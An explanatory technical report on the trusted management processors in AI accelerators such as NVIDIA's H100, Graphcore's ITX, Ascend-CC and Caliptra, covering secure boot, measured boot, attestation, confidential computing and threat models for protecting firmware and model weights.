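# Isolated management processors in AI accelerators: protecting firmware, runtime settings and model weights

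## What the trusted and untrusted parts of an accelerator do

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. NVIDIA's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU), for example, has many compute cores and its own fast memory. The same silicon also contains several much smaller processors that take no part in the arithmetic. They check the chip's software at start-up, hold its secret keys, apply its settings and report its state to the outside. These management processors, their firmware (the low-level code they run) and the links that reach them form the accelerator's management plane. The compute plane consists of the compute cores, their memory and the code of whatever job is training or running a model.

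The split matters for security because the management plane sets the limits within which the compute plane runs. If an attacker can run any code on the compute cores but cannot reach the management processors, the owner can still reset the chip, wipe its memory and check which firmware it is running. If the attacker controls the management processors, the owner cannot rely on the chip's reports about itself or on any protection that those processors switch on.

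### From power-on to a running model

The DGX H100 is a server that NVIDIA builds around eight H100 GPUs. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* divides it into a motherboard tray, which holds the CPUs, and a GPU tray, which holds the GPUs and the switch chips that connect them.

The motherboard tray also holds the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administrators use to manage the server over a network. It runs independently of the server's operating system and, according to the NSA, keeps working when the server is shut down. It reads temperatures, voltages and fan speeds, and it can cycle the power and deliver new firmware to other components. Its firmware can access all the resources of its host system, according to SecurityWeek's account of US government guidance.

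On this server, a separate chip, which NVIDIA calls an external root of trust, checks the BMC's firmware before it runs. A root of trust is a component that everyone has to assume works correctly, because nothing earlier could have checked it. NVIDIA's *Version 1.1.0*, a firmware list for the server, lists one such chip for the BMC, another for the BIOS (the CPU's start-up firmware) and a third for the GPU tray. A root-of-trust chip can read the stored firmware of the component it checks and keep that component from starting.

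The check uses a hash function and a digital signature. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, for example, turns a ten-megabyte firmware image into 256 bits, and flipping one bit of the image changes about half of them. To create a digital signature, the vendor signs the hash of a new image with a private key. Any chip that has the matching public key can confirm that the vendor signed exactly this image, but it cannot produce the signature itself. Secure boot means starting a processor only with code that passes this check. If an intruder changes a single instruction in the BMC's firmware, the hash no longer matches the one the vendor signed, and the BMC does not start with that image.

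The first processor to run inside the GPU is an on-chip security processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs the H100's start-up from driver code, patents and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. According to this reconstruction, the external root-of-trust chip and code fixed permanently in the GPU each check the security processor's firmware. Security processors also guard the chip's fuses, which are bits that the manufacturer can change once, irreversibly. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the fuses of each H100 at the factory, and only one security engine on the chip can read it.

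The on-chip control processor starts next. It initialises the GPU and manages its resources, and it can copy data into and out of the GPU's protected memory, so it can read whatever a job has loaded there. Its firmware comes through the host, meaning the server's main CPU with its operating system, hypervisor and drivers. NVIDIA's driver unpacks the firmware, places it in ordinary host memory and sends the address to the security processor. The security processor copies the first piece and verifies its signature, and that piece then loads and verifies the rest.

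Apple's *Peripheral processor security in Mac computers* describes a similar design, in which a small processor downloads verified firmware from the main CPU at every start so that an attacker cannot persist on it. The Mac's small processor can rely on the main CPU for a good copy, but the H100 has to do the checking itself because the host of a rented AI server may be the attacker.

Once the GPU is running, the host driver configures it and sends it work. In ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory, as Gu and colleagues note, and can therefore read the model. Much of the traffic between host and GPU uses direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the CPU. For example, a GPU can fetch the next batch of training data from host memory while the CPU does something else. DMA is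 also a risk, because a device with unrestricted access to memory could read a password stored there.

Some of the network cards that bring data to the server are data processing units (DPUs), which have their own processors and run networking and storage for the host. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* lists a BlueField-3 DPU. A DPU can read any unencrypted traffic that passes through it and can change the rules for where traffic goes. In the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system, NVIDIA places the DPU in a separate domain outside the customer's host, where the operator manages security policy and telemetry. The DPU also has dedicated connections for provisioning the cards that carry the customer's own traffic. NVIDIA announced this design at the CES trade show in 2026.

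At this point the owner of a model may want to know what the server is running before sending anything to it. Secure boot doesn't settle that. A correctly signed but outdated image with a known flaw can pass the signature check, and a remote customer sees no difference. Measured boot supplies a record: as each piece of code or each setting loads, a trusted processor stores its hash. Trusted Firmware-A's *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)* documents how a security core in Arm's reference design does this. The core adds a new measurement $m$ to a storage slot by the rule

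$$v_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Hash}(v_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $v$ is the slot's value and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. Say the slot starts at zero, and the machine loads image A (with hash $a$) and then image B (with hash $b$). The slot ends at $\mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{Hash}(0 \,\|\, a) \,\|\, b)$. Loading B first, or leaving A out, gives a different value. Only a reset clears the slot, so malicious code cannot erase a hash that went in before the code began to run.

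In attestation, the device signs a report of its identity and recorded state so that a remote party can check them. An H100's report holds 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. A lab that rents a GPU could make this comparison before sending its model, and withhold the model if any record differs.

The lab may also want protection from the people who run the server, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to provide. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) defines a TEE as a hardware feature that isolates computations even from the operating system and the machine's physical owner. With a TEE on the CPU, a cloud administrator who copies the memory of a customer's virtual machine gets only ciphertext. NVIDIA extended TEEs to GPUs with Hopper, the H100's generation.

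The compute cores read and change the model, the users' inputs and all the intermediate results, and they need all of this data unencrypted. A TEE on the GPU can encrypt data on its way in and out, but Gu and colleagues stress that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the job runs.

### Why the two planes are separate

Job code is large and changes daily. A training run uses a framework, mathematical libraries, compiler output and a researcher's latest edits, and nobody reviews all of it. On a shared machine, the job may belong to a stranger. AI agents now run untrusted code on the compute plane too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against the most capable states, confines experiments run by AI models to environments separate from the most sensitive models.

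Management code can be much smaller, because it has less to do. After start-up, Arm's security core sits idle except when it answers a request. *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open-source root-of-trust block for data-centre chips, has a deliberately minimal scope. Less code means a smaller trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For example, if the claim that no job can replace the firmware depends only on a few thousand lines of start-up code, a competent team can audit them. The audit will probably never happen if the claim also depends on a general-purpose operating system and a GPU driver.

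Real hardware only partly fits this picture. Regenscheid (2017) writes in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, that device makers have historically modified firmware rarely. The H100's control processor is an exception, because NVIDIA typically bundles its firmware with driver releases, which makes it easy to update. Gu and colleagues also decoded 1,588 types of command on the channel between the driver and the control processor. That is a large attack surface for a trusted component, since a flaw in the handling of any one command could matter. The start-up code fixed in the silicon fits the picture much better.

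The trusted part can also extend beyond the chip. When a customer uses the GPU's TEE, NVIDIA's driver runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine and keeps full control over the GPU's configuration, so the trusted computing base includes that virtual machine and the CPU features that protect it. Thiergart and colleagues consider it a gap in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, that memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU. They want the accelerator to be able to reject the host's requests by itself.

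Besides the processors above, the DGX guide lists firmware for PCIe switches, signal repeaters, solid-state drives and several kinds of network card. Regenscheid allows for tens or hundreds of microcontrollers in one system. Each could give an attacker a foothold, which is why Apple tries to avoid designs that need extra processors with firmware.

### Firmware, runtime settings and model weights

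An attacker who replaces a management processor's firmware gains control that lasts after the job ends and, if the malicious code is in permanent storage, after the operating system is reinstalled. The code can then attack the main CPU or capture data directly. Apple gives the example of an infected Ethernet device that reads the contents of unencrypted packets. The attacker may also just want to disable the machine, and Regenscheid warns that a successful attack on firmware could leave a system permanently inoperable or require its manufacturer to reprogram it.

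Runtime settings are the register values, modes and memory maps that control how the accelerator behaves while it runs. The risk is that someone switches off a protection. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a debug capability that lets an operator read any tenant's raw, unencrypted registers. Switching it on requires no code changes, so every signature check still passes.

Another reason settings are harder to defend than firmware is that, as Regenscheid concedes, operating systems and device drivers expect to be able to change some of them. Forcing all changes through a defined interface helps, but a malicious driver can still use that interface to make a change that is correctly formatted but wrong.

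The weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and they carry most of its value. A thief who copies them keeps the model even if the server is later repaired. An attacker who can write to the GPU's memory could also change the weights so that the model fails on certain inputs, and ordinary tests might well miss the change.

Under NIST's guidelines, a platform must protect its firmware and "critical data" from unauthorised change, detect corruption when protection fails, and then recover a good state. Regenscheid uses "critical data" to cover data such as configuration settings and security policies. NIST kept all three requirements in the final version, Special Publication 800-193, released in May 2018. For firmware, this means a processor accepts only signed updates, checks its stored image at start-up, and has a sound copy to fall back on.

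The three duties fit runtime settings and model weights less closely. Regenscheid describes critical data as typically persisting across power cycles, but many runtime settings are held in registers that lose their contents when the power goes off. The duties also cover integrity and not secrecy, so a server could carry out all three perfectly while somebody copied the weights.

### Five attackers

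The hostile job starts with the least access, only permission to run code on the compute cores. It might be another customer's program, or a laboratory's own training run that includes a poisoned software package. Gu and colleagues cite published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that assume roughly this level of access, including leaks through shared caches and failures of isolation between partitions of one GPU.

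An attacker who has compromised the host is far more powerful. This attacker controls the operating system and the hypervisor, and can watch and alter traffic to the GPU, try to install other firmware on it, or detach it and assign it to a different virtual machine. The GPU's TEE exists mainly to withstand this attacker.

An attacker on a compromised management network can reach the BMC without touching the host's operating system. According to NVIDIA's instructions, an administrator updating a DGX server's firmware over this network needs the BMC's network address, a user name and a password. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, warns that operators often fail to harden credentials and segment networks.

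A person with physical access can tap the wires between chips, swap components, or disturb a processor's voltage at the moment it checks a signature. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes someone who intercepts traffic between the CPU and GPU but excludes someone who opens the chip package to probe inside it. CHIPS Alliance also excludes attacks that require opening the package. Thiergart and colleagues, who plan for state attackers, want tamper protection for the compute cores and memory.

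The supplier or insider either acts before the first check or has the authority to pass it. A factory worker might record the secrets as they are written into the fuses. An engineer with access to the signing key could sign malicious firmware, which secure boot would accept as genuine.

These positions can combine, as when a hostile job breaks out of its virtual machine and compromises the host. Attackers in any position can also vary in skill and funding. For the most capable attackers, Thiergart and colleagues assume the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

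Pairing each of the five attackers with each of the three assets gives fifteen questions to ask about any accelerator. These questions cover only theft and tampering. Whoever controls the host can always stop the machine from working, and NVIDIA does not guarantee that its TEE will prevent this.

| Attacker | Firmware: can they install or alter it? | Runtime settings: can they switch a protection off? | Weights: can they copy or alter them? |
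|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile job | | | |
| Compromised host | | | |
| Compromised management network | | | |
| Person with physical access | | | |
| Supplier or insider | | | |

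## Choosing what the trusted processor controls

The designer of a management processor has four choices. The processor can be a separate chip on the circuit board or a block on the accelerator's own die, the silicon that holds the compute cores. It can only record the code that the other processors load, or it can also block that code from running. Its design can be secret or public. It can rely on a TEE in the host's CPU or treat the entire host as hostile.

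Four existing architectures differ in what the trusted processor controls. NVIDIA's confidential computing, a commercial product since the H100, extends a CPU's TEE to the GPU. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), experimental security hardware that Microsoft and Graphcore built into Graphcore's AI chip, the IPU. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) protects models on a Huawei accelerator by rewriting its firmware, without changing the hardware. Caliptra, the narrowest of the four, covers start-up and identity for any data-centre chip and mostly leaves the protection of running jobs to the chip's maker.

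ITX and Ascend-CC are research prototypes, and Vaswani and colleagues wrote that ITX needed significant work before it could go into production. The prototypes are useful as evidence that an accelerator can protect a model without help from the host.

| | NVIDIA H100 | ITX | Ascend-CC | Caliptra 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | On the die, plus an external chip on some boards | Separate chip on the board | On the die | On the die |
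| What the trusted processors do | Check firmware, sign reports, set up protected memory | Sign reports, shut out the host, load keys, start the job | Filter the host's commands, check each job's sequence of programs | Passive mode: record and sign. Subsystem mode: also check firmware and release it to run |
| Design | Closed firmware and hardware, some open drivers | Described in a research paper | Described in a research paper | Open circuit design and firmware |
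| TEE on the host's CPU | Required | Not required | Not required | Up to the chip's maker |

### A separate chip or a block on the die

The root of trust in ITX is a separate chip, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). Vaswani and colleagues chose an off-the-shelf STMicroelectronics microcontroller for it, partly because it has flash memory that accepts start-up code only once and a mode that closes its debugging ports. The circuits that carry out the CCU's commands are on the IPU itself, including engines that encrypt traffic and support for a mode that shuts the host out. These circuits take up less than 1% of the IPU and leave its compute cores and their memory unchanged.

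The weak point is the connection between the CCU and the IPU, which runs through another microcontroller that manages the board's power. Users therefore also have to trust that controller's firmware and the links on either side of it. Someone with a probe on one of those links could, for example, change the settings that the CCU reads before it signs a report on them. The designers also had to tie the chips' reset lines together so that nobody can restart one chip alone. Vaswani and colleagues attribute the separate chip to constraints on the prototype and propose moving the root of trust onto the IPU's die in a later generation.

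CHIPS Alliance puts Caliptra on the die for much the same reason. A separate root of trust typically checks firmware in a flash chip on the board. An attacker of reasonable skill can fit an interposer, a small device on the wires that passes a genuine image to the root of trust and then a different one to the processor. Putting the root of trust on the die leaves far fewer wires exposed. CHIPS Alliance does allow a separate chip to handle updates and recovery. It sees no loss of security in this, because a person with access to the board can block a repair wherever the repair logic sits.

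NVIDIA combines the two approaches by checking the first firmware the H100 loads twice. On boards that have the external chip, a Microchip CEC1736, an attacker who gets past that chip's check must still get past the code fixed in the GPU.

### Recording firmware or deciding whether it runs

Caliptra has two modes, which differ in how much control they give the root of trust. In passive mode, the only one in version 1, the chip's own start-up code fetches each piece of firmware, hashes it, passes the hash to Caliptra and then runs the firmware. Caliptra stores the hashes and later signs a report of them. It does not control the firmware's storage or stop a bad image from running, so such an image only shows up afterwards, in the report.

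The report is accurate only if the hashes that go into it are. CHIPS Alliance's threat model lists a chip that sends Caliptra manipulated measurements, but gives no countermeasure. The damage is limited because each stage of the start-up hashes the next stage before running it. If the third stage is malicious, the second has already sent Caliptra the third stage's hash, which will appear in the report, but anything the third stage sends afterwards can't be trusted.

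Caliptra can hold at most eight measurements before its main firmware loads. If the chip needs to record more, it has to disable attestation until the next cold reset. This rule is sensible because a signed report with a missing measurement could lead a customer to trust a chip that had loaded something harmful.

Passive mode requires little work from the chip's maker, who can keep an existing start-up process and add a few calls to Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance wants this kind of minimal scope because it makes adoption faster. But passive mode is a poor fit for runtime settings. Firmware that matched its hash when it loaded usually stays the same until the next restart, whereas a driver can change a register a millisecond after the attestation report goes out. CHIPS Alliance accepts that the root of trust must control the configuration in order to measure and attest it.

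Subsystem mode, new in version 2, gives the root of trust more of that control. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) makes Caliptra the root of trust for the whole chip and adds a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit, which runs the chip maker's own firmware. Until Caliptra has checked and released this firmware image, only Caliptra can read or write the memory that holds it. Afterwards, the control unit must get Caliptra's authorisation for every other piece of firmware the chip needs. A component such as the BMC can deliver the first images but cannot control whether they run.

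The Manufacturer Control Unit controls resets, applies the chip's initial settings and enforces the manufacturer's security policies. It has no cryptographic functions, so it relies on Caliptra for every signature and integrity check. Caliptra holds the keys but doesn't run the manufacturer's code, so a bug in that code should not expose the chip's identity key. This separation matters because the manufacturer's code will differ from one product to the next and fewer people will review it.

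The bug can still do harm because the Manufacturer Control Unit can change settings across the chip. If an attacker takes over the unit while it is running, Caliptra's record will show the correct hash of the firmware that loaded, even though the debug mode may be on.

Subsystem mode also enlarges the trusted computing base by adding the second processor, controllers for the chip's fuses and life-cycle state (whether it is still in the factory, in use or unlocked for debugging), and a recovery interface. The recovery interface is there because a root of trust that blocks bad firmware can leave a machine with no firmware to run.

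### Open and closed designs

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its main GPU driver but not the firmware or circuits of its management processors. To find out what those processors do, Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University modified the open drivers to log which processor received each command. For the closed parts of NVIDIA's software, they loaded altered libraries that recorded calls. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. The patents contain more technical detail than the company's white papers, but lawyers write patent claims to cover as many designs as possible, so a claim may not match the chip NVIDIA built.

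Gu and colleagues concluded that three processors share the work. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware of the control processor, which NVIDIA calls the GPU System Processor. The control processor manages the GPU and agrees on a master secret with the driver, and both sides derive all the keys that protect their traffic from that secret. The third processor, SEC2, sets up the protected region of the GPU's memory, switches the GPU into confidential mode, signs the attestation reports, verifies signed commands and wipes memory between uses.

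It is unclear which processor handles attestation and the switch to confidential mode. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA's engineers assigned both to the Foundation Security Processor, but the patents assign both to SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair as long as both are sound, but if somebody finds a flaw in one, owners will need to know whether that processor could reach the signing key, and currently only NVIDIA can tell them.

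SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so the signals it sends the driver when it has finished wiping memory are unprotected, and a hostile host could alter them. Gu and colleagues could not work out why NVIDIA built it this way. It might be an oversight, or a protection elsewhere might make it harmless, and a reviewer could check if the design were open.

Gu and colleagues' findings are less certain for parts of the system further from the open driver. Most of the traffic between an AI job and the GPU passes through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed programming platform, and they offer only what they call "reasoned speculation" about that path. They also have to redo their analysis when the hardware changes. For example, the driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the control processor in Blackwell, which the Foundation Security Processor did in the H100.

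A closed design slows attackers as well as honest reviewers, but it probably hinders the reviewers more than it hinders a state. Gu and colleagues were a team of eight, while the attackers that frontier laboratories worry about most are states that could put a thousand people on the same task.

Caliptra, a root of trust, is the main attempt at an open alternative. CHIPS Alliance publishes its specification, firmware and circuit source code, and intends chip makers to use all of it unmodified. Anyone can contribute. The four founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, make up the technical committee. According to CHIPS Alliance, the committee settles major questions by a three-quarters vote. NVIDIA therefore helps govern Caliptra, although the management processors in its H100 remain closed.

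Publishing the source code leaves several gaps. Caliptra does not cover how a factory turns the circuits into silicon, physical countermeasures in the layout, or certification of the finished product. The firmware on the Manufacturer Control Unit belongs to each chip maker, who may keep it secret. A bug in the shared start-up code would reach every chip that contains that version, and it would be hard to patch because the code is fixed in silicon.

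Buyers also can't easily tell which accelerators contain Caliptra. The Open Compute Project, where the four companies first announced it, presented it as a block for future CPUs, GPUs and solid-state drives. CHIPS Alliance reports commitments to put it into Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips, and Microsoft speaks of "broad adoption" since version 1.0. Axiado, a chip company, says its platform-security chip includes Caliptra, but that chip guards servers and is not an AI accelerator. These statements concern product families or other kinds of chip, so a buyer would need to ask the vendor whether a particular accelerator has Caliptra, and in which version and mode. The version matters because version 1 has only passive mode, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the circuit code for version 2.1 as recently as October 2025.

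### Trusting the host's TEE

NVIDIA's confidential computing requires a TEE on the CPU, in the form of a confidential virtual machine that contains the driver. AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX isolates this virtual machine from the rest of the host, and the model and data sit in it before they go to the GPU.

This arrangement lets customers run existing programs unchanged, and a large driver that would be hard to fit onto a small management processor can stay where it is. The GPU also provides part of the protection. In confidential mode, its hardware blocks the host from accessing the protected region of GPU memory.

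The GPU driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, where it holds the session keys and sends commands to the GPU. An attacker who breaks into that virtual machine gets the keys and can send commands that the GPU can't distinguish from the customer's. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX, published between 2022 and 2026. AMD and Intel can fix such flaws with firmware and microcode updates, so the security of a model on an NVIDIA GPU depends partly on how quickly the operator installs those updates.

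Excluding the host is harder, because the accelerator has to get its instructions from somewhere. ITX does this by fixing the instructions in advance. The model's owner compiles the training job on a trusted machine elsewhere, then encrypts and uploads it. The owners of the training data encrypt and upload their data too. The host passes the encrypted files along and requests that the CCU prepare the IPU. The CCU shuts the host out, wipes the IPU's memory and signs a report of the chip's state. If the owners are satisfied with the report, they send their decryption keys to the CCU in encrypted form, and the job begins. The host can still end the job at any time, but it can't read or change it.

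This works because the IPU's compiler decides before the job starts which core does what and when data moves, so the compiled program defines the entire computation. On a GPU, the host's software decides during the run which program to launch next. A GPU without trusted host software would therefore need another way to tell good instructions from bad ones.

In Vaswani and colleagues' tests of standard training jobs on a development board, ITX added less than 5% to the running time and was up to 17 times faster than training inside a TEE on an AMD CPU. Users still have to trust the compiler, however, because the IPU will run the wrong program if the compiler is malicious. When several organisations train a model together, Vaswani and colleagues suggest that each compile the job separately and check that the compiled programs match.

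Dhar and colleagues object that ITX needs extensive hardware changes and rules out interactive work, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result. The first objection can hold even though the added circuits take up less than 1% of the chip, because they have to be in the silicon from the start and nobody can add them to an accelerator already in a data centre.

Ascend-CC runs on an existing chip, the Ascend 910A. As usual, the host runs PyTorch, a standard AI framework, and sends the accelerator a queue of tasks. Each task points to an operator, a small program for a step such as multiplying two matrices. In Ascend-CC, however, the accelerator's control CPU, a general-purpose core next to the compute cores, intercepts the host's commands and blocks the debugging commands, which would let the host inspect memory.

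Encryption alone would not be enough here, because the host could add a task that copies some of the weights into the job's results, and the accelerator would carry it out. Dhar and colleagues prevent this with task attestation, which checks that the queue contains the right operators in the right order. The check uses message authentication codes (MACs), short tags computed from a message and a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid tag.

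Say a job has three operators: $B_1$ copies in two matrices, $B_2$ multiplies them and $B_3$ copies out the result. The model's owner shares a key $K_M$ with the accelerator, and computes a tag over the sequence:

$$T = \mathrm{MAC}_{K_M}(B_1, B_2, B_3)$$

The model's owner sends $T$ to the data's owner, who shares a different key, $K_D$, with the accelerator. The host chooses where in the accelerator's memory to put the operators and sends the list of addresses, $A$, to the data's owner as well. The data's owner returns two tags:

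$$P_1 = \mathrm{MAC}_{K_D}(A), \qquad P_2 = \mathrm{MAC}_{K_D}(T)$$

When the host sends the start command, the accelerator first removes the host's access to the model, the data and the task queue. It then recomputes $P_1$ from the addresses in the queue and $P_2$ from the operators at those addresses. It decrypts the weights only if both tags match.

Suppose the host has slipped a fourth task into the queue. The queue now holds four addresses, so $P_1$ doesn't match and the job stops. The host could try to avoid this by asking the data's owner to approve all four addresses. Then $P_1$ would match, but the accelerator would find four operators where the model's owner had tagged three, and $P_2$ would fail.

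After the run, the accelerator encrypts the result with the data owner's key before giving the host access to that part of memory again. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, Dhar and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028% for one with 8 billion, in addition to a one-off set-up.

The trusted part of Ascend-CC is much bigger than the few thousand lines of code that a team could audit. The control CPU runs a minimal version of Linux, and the design's security also depends on the task scheduler, the memory manager and the driver for the link to the host. Ascend-CC takes the host's operating system out of the trusted computing base but leaves the accelerator's smaller one in it. This is still an improvement, because the cloud provider's administrators have no accounts on the accelerator's system, which accepts only firmware that the manufacturer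 has signed.

Both prototypes give the whole accelerator to one job at a time, so no hostile job can run alongside it and spy through shared hardware. Cloud providers may not like to give up sharing, but large models leave little memory for other jobs. Dhar and colleagues found that Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters filled over 90% of the Ascend's 32 gigabytes of memory.

### The SL5 requirement

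The strictest buyers may soon insist on excluding the host. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) looks ahead to 2028 or 2029 and requires the accelerator to be its own security domain. The accelerator must block the host from any memory that contains sensitive data and control that configuration itself, so that even a host with full privileges cannot override it. It must cut off the host's access before decrypting anything and finish encrypting the results before restoring that access.

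Ascend-CC follows this order, and Thiergart and colleagues call it promising. They also mention an alternative that would not need the vendor's help. A laboratory could fuse many operators into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing, which would leave a hostile host with fewer pieces to rearrange. The draft leaves open whether either method can handle everything a laboratory does, from training to research on a model's inner workings.

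Blackwell doesn't meet this requirement because it depends on the CPU's TEE. NVIDIA also treats the rest of the host as hostile, so the disagreement is only about whether to trust the confidential virtual machine. Trusting it seems reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who needs somewhere to run the rest of the program anyway and whose data there would be exposed by a flaw in SEV-SNP even if the GPU were perfect. But a laboratory guarding its most valuable weights against a state can prepare its jobs elsewhere and send the accelerator only encrypted files, in which case the CPU's TEE is an additional point of failure.

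Such a laboratory would also lose less by adopting something like ITX. Most AI developers would find ITX's ban on interactive work a serious nuisance, but the draft already bans interactive coding on the machines that hold these laboratories' most sensitive models, and requires staff to test and sign all code before it goes there.

AMD and Intel have designed "trusted I/O" schemes, in which a confidential virtual machine verifies a device and then lets it read protected memory directly. At present, data for a confidential GPU has to be encrypted and passed through a buffer that the host can see, which slows transfers. With trusted I/O, the virtual machine has to trust the GPU with its memory, while the GPU still runs the commands the virtual machine sends. Gu and colleagues expect Blackwell to support trusted I/O, although both Hopper and Blackwell still used the buffer with version 590 of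 NVIDIA's driver. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the kernel's first support for encrypting the link and authenticating the device.

A laboratory that wants an accelerator to meet the SL5 draft therefore has to ask for the necessary features early. Thiergart and colleagues advise writing them into purchase contracts while the vendor is still working on the chip's architecture, because hardware security takes years to develop and it is too late to change a finished design. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

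## Authenticating firmware at power-on

All of these architectures depend on the management processor running the right firmware. Secure boot has to ensure this even though the firmware is often loaded from storage or memory that the attacker controls.

### The boot procedure

A typical secure boot has seven steps:

1. The processor starts running its boot code, which the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. This code has to come first because nothing earlier could check it, and an attacker can't replace it.
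2. The boot code reads a hash of the vendor's public key from the fuses. It needs a reference that nobody can change, because the firmware image brings its own copy of the public key and an attacker could put a different key there.
3. It copies the image into private memory, which the sender cannot write to. All later steps use this copy.
4. It checks the key against the fuses, the signature against the key, and the version number against a stored minimum.
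5. It records the image's hash. If it waited until the image was running, malicious code could falsify its own record.
6. It locks or erases its own secrets. It can't do so earlier, because it needs a secret to derive the next stage's key from the hash it has just recorded. It can't do so later, because the next stage could then read that secret.
7. It hands control to the new firmware.

Caliptra, for example, links the checks in the fourth step through hashes and signatures. Its fuses hold one 48-byte hash that represents up to 36 public keys. The image starts with a list of hashes of these keys, followed by the keys in use, the signatures, a short header and a table of contents. The vendor signs only the header, which contains a hash of the table. The table contains a hash of each piece of firmware. CHIPS Alliance chose this layout so that the boot code verifies fewer signatures.

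Suppose an attacker changes one instruction in the firmware. The firmware's hash no longer matches the table, and correcting the table means it no longer matches the header. Correcting the header invalidates the vendor's signature. The attacker can sign the header with a different key, but that key's hash isn't on the list, and adding it changes the list's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the fuses.

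A chip whose fuses are still blank lacks this protection. On such a chip, which CHIPS Alliance calls "unprovisioned", Caliptra starts firmware even if the vendor's key doesn't match, and it skips the version check. Engineers need this state when they first test new hardware. But a chip that leaves the factory in this state will run firmware signed with anybody's key, so a buyer should confirm that the vendor has programmed the fuses.

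Caliptra compares the version number last. The *Mask ROM Specification* for OpenTitan, another open root of trust, has the boot code check the header, including the fields that prevent rollback, before the signature. Either order is safe if the signature covers the version number and the firmware doesn't run until both checks have passed. With OpenTitan's order, however, the boot code processes fields such as the start address before authenticating them. No design avoids this entirely. Caliptra, for example, has to read an unsigned list of keys before it can verify anything.

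The boot code's own calculations must also be reliable. At start-up, Caliptra tests its signature and hash functions on problems with known answers, and the boot fails if an answer is wrong. Its ML-DSA signature check returns one 32-bit pattern for success and its inverse for failure, which makes it harder for an attacker to turn a failure into a success by disturbing the chip's voltage.

### Checking an image and then reading it again

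The private copy prevents a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, which is easy to introduce. Without the copy, boot code might read an image from host memory, verify its signature, and then read the image from host memory again to run it. A hostile host could supply the genuine image for the first read and replace it before the second, so the chip would run unchecked code. An interposer on the wires to a flash chip can exploit the same flaw.

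The error can affect a single number, such as the image's length. Suppose the boot code reads the length from shared memory, checks that many bytes, and reads the length again when it copies the image. If the host has increased the length from 100 to 120 kilobytes between the two reads, the last 20 kilobytes run unchecked.

Copying the firmware before authenticating it solves the problem only if the attacker can't write to the copy. In Caliptra's subsystem mode, the closed memory that holds the Manufacturer Control Unit's firmware meets this condition.

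### The H100's chain

The forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* gives the order in which the H100's processors start. Gu and colleagues used this thread for their account of the chip. An external root-of-trust chip starts first if the board has one, followed by the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor (which manages the GPU) and SEC2. The person who answered in the thread calls this order only "roughly" correct.

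The external chip controls the board's flash memory and accepts or rejects updates, so NVIDIA also has it read and check the flash contents. The Foundation Security Processor's boot code then makes the second check.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the next stage on Hopper and Blackwell. The security processor starts as soon as the GPU has power, without help from the host. The host's driver waits for the security processor to finish its secure boot, then sends it a single message. The message contains the address of the first part of the GPU System Processor's firmware (the part that will verify the rest), a hash, a public key and a signature. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the driver had to extract start-up code from another firmware image and manage several stages across two processors.

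The driver runs on a host that may be hostile, but the chip doesn't need to trust it to deliver the firmware unchanged. If the driver alters the image, the signature check fails. Swapping the image after the security processor has copied it has no effect. The driver can therefore interfere only by withholding the image.

A hostile driver can still send a genuine but outdated image, which only a minimum version number will stop. It also supplies values that NVIDIA can't sign in advance because they depend on the machine. For example, Gu and colleagues found that the driver calculates how much memory the firmware needs, and the first part of the firmware uses these figures to reserve a region on the GPU. It then copies the rest of the image there and checks it. A bug in how it handles a false figure could let the driver compromise the firmware, even though every signature is genuine. The host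 must also be unable to write to the reserved region between the check and the launch.

The driver also supplies the public key. If the security processor accepted any key, a hostile driver could sign its own firmware and send the matching key with it. NVIDIA presumably prevents this by comparing the key with a value fixed in the chip, as Caliptra does, but the Linux kernel documentation mentions only that the security processor verifies the signature against the key and hash it receives.

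The link to SEC2 is the least certain. According to the forum answer, the GPU System Processor starts SEC2, but this happens inside the GPU, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. According to a reply in another thread, *About CE and SEC2*, SEC2 is an internal name that NVIDIA doesn't document further.

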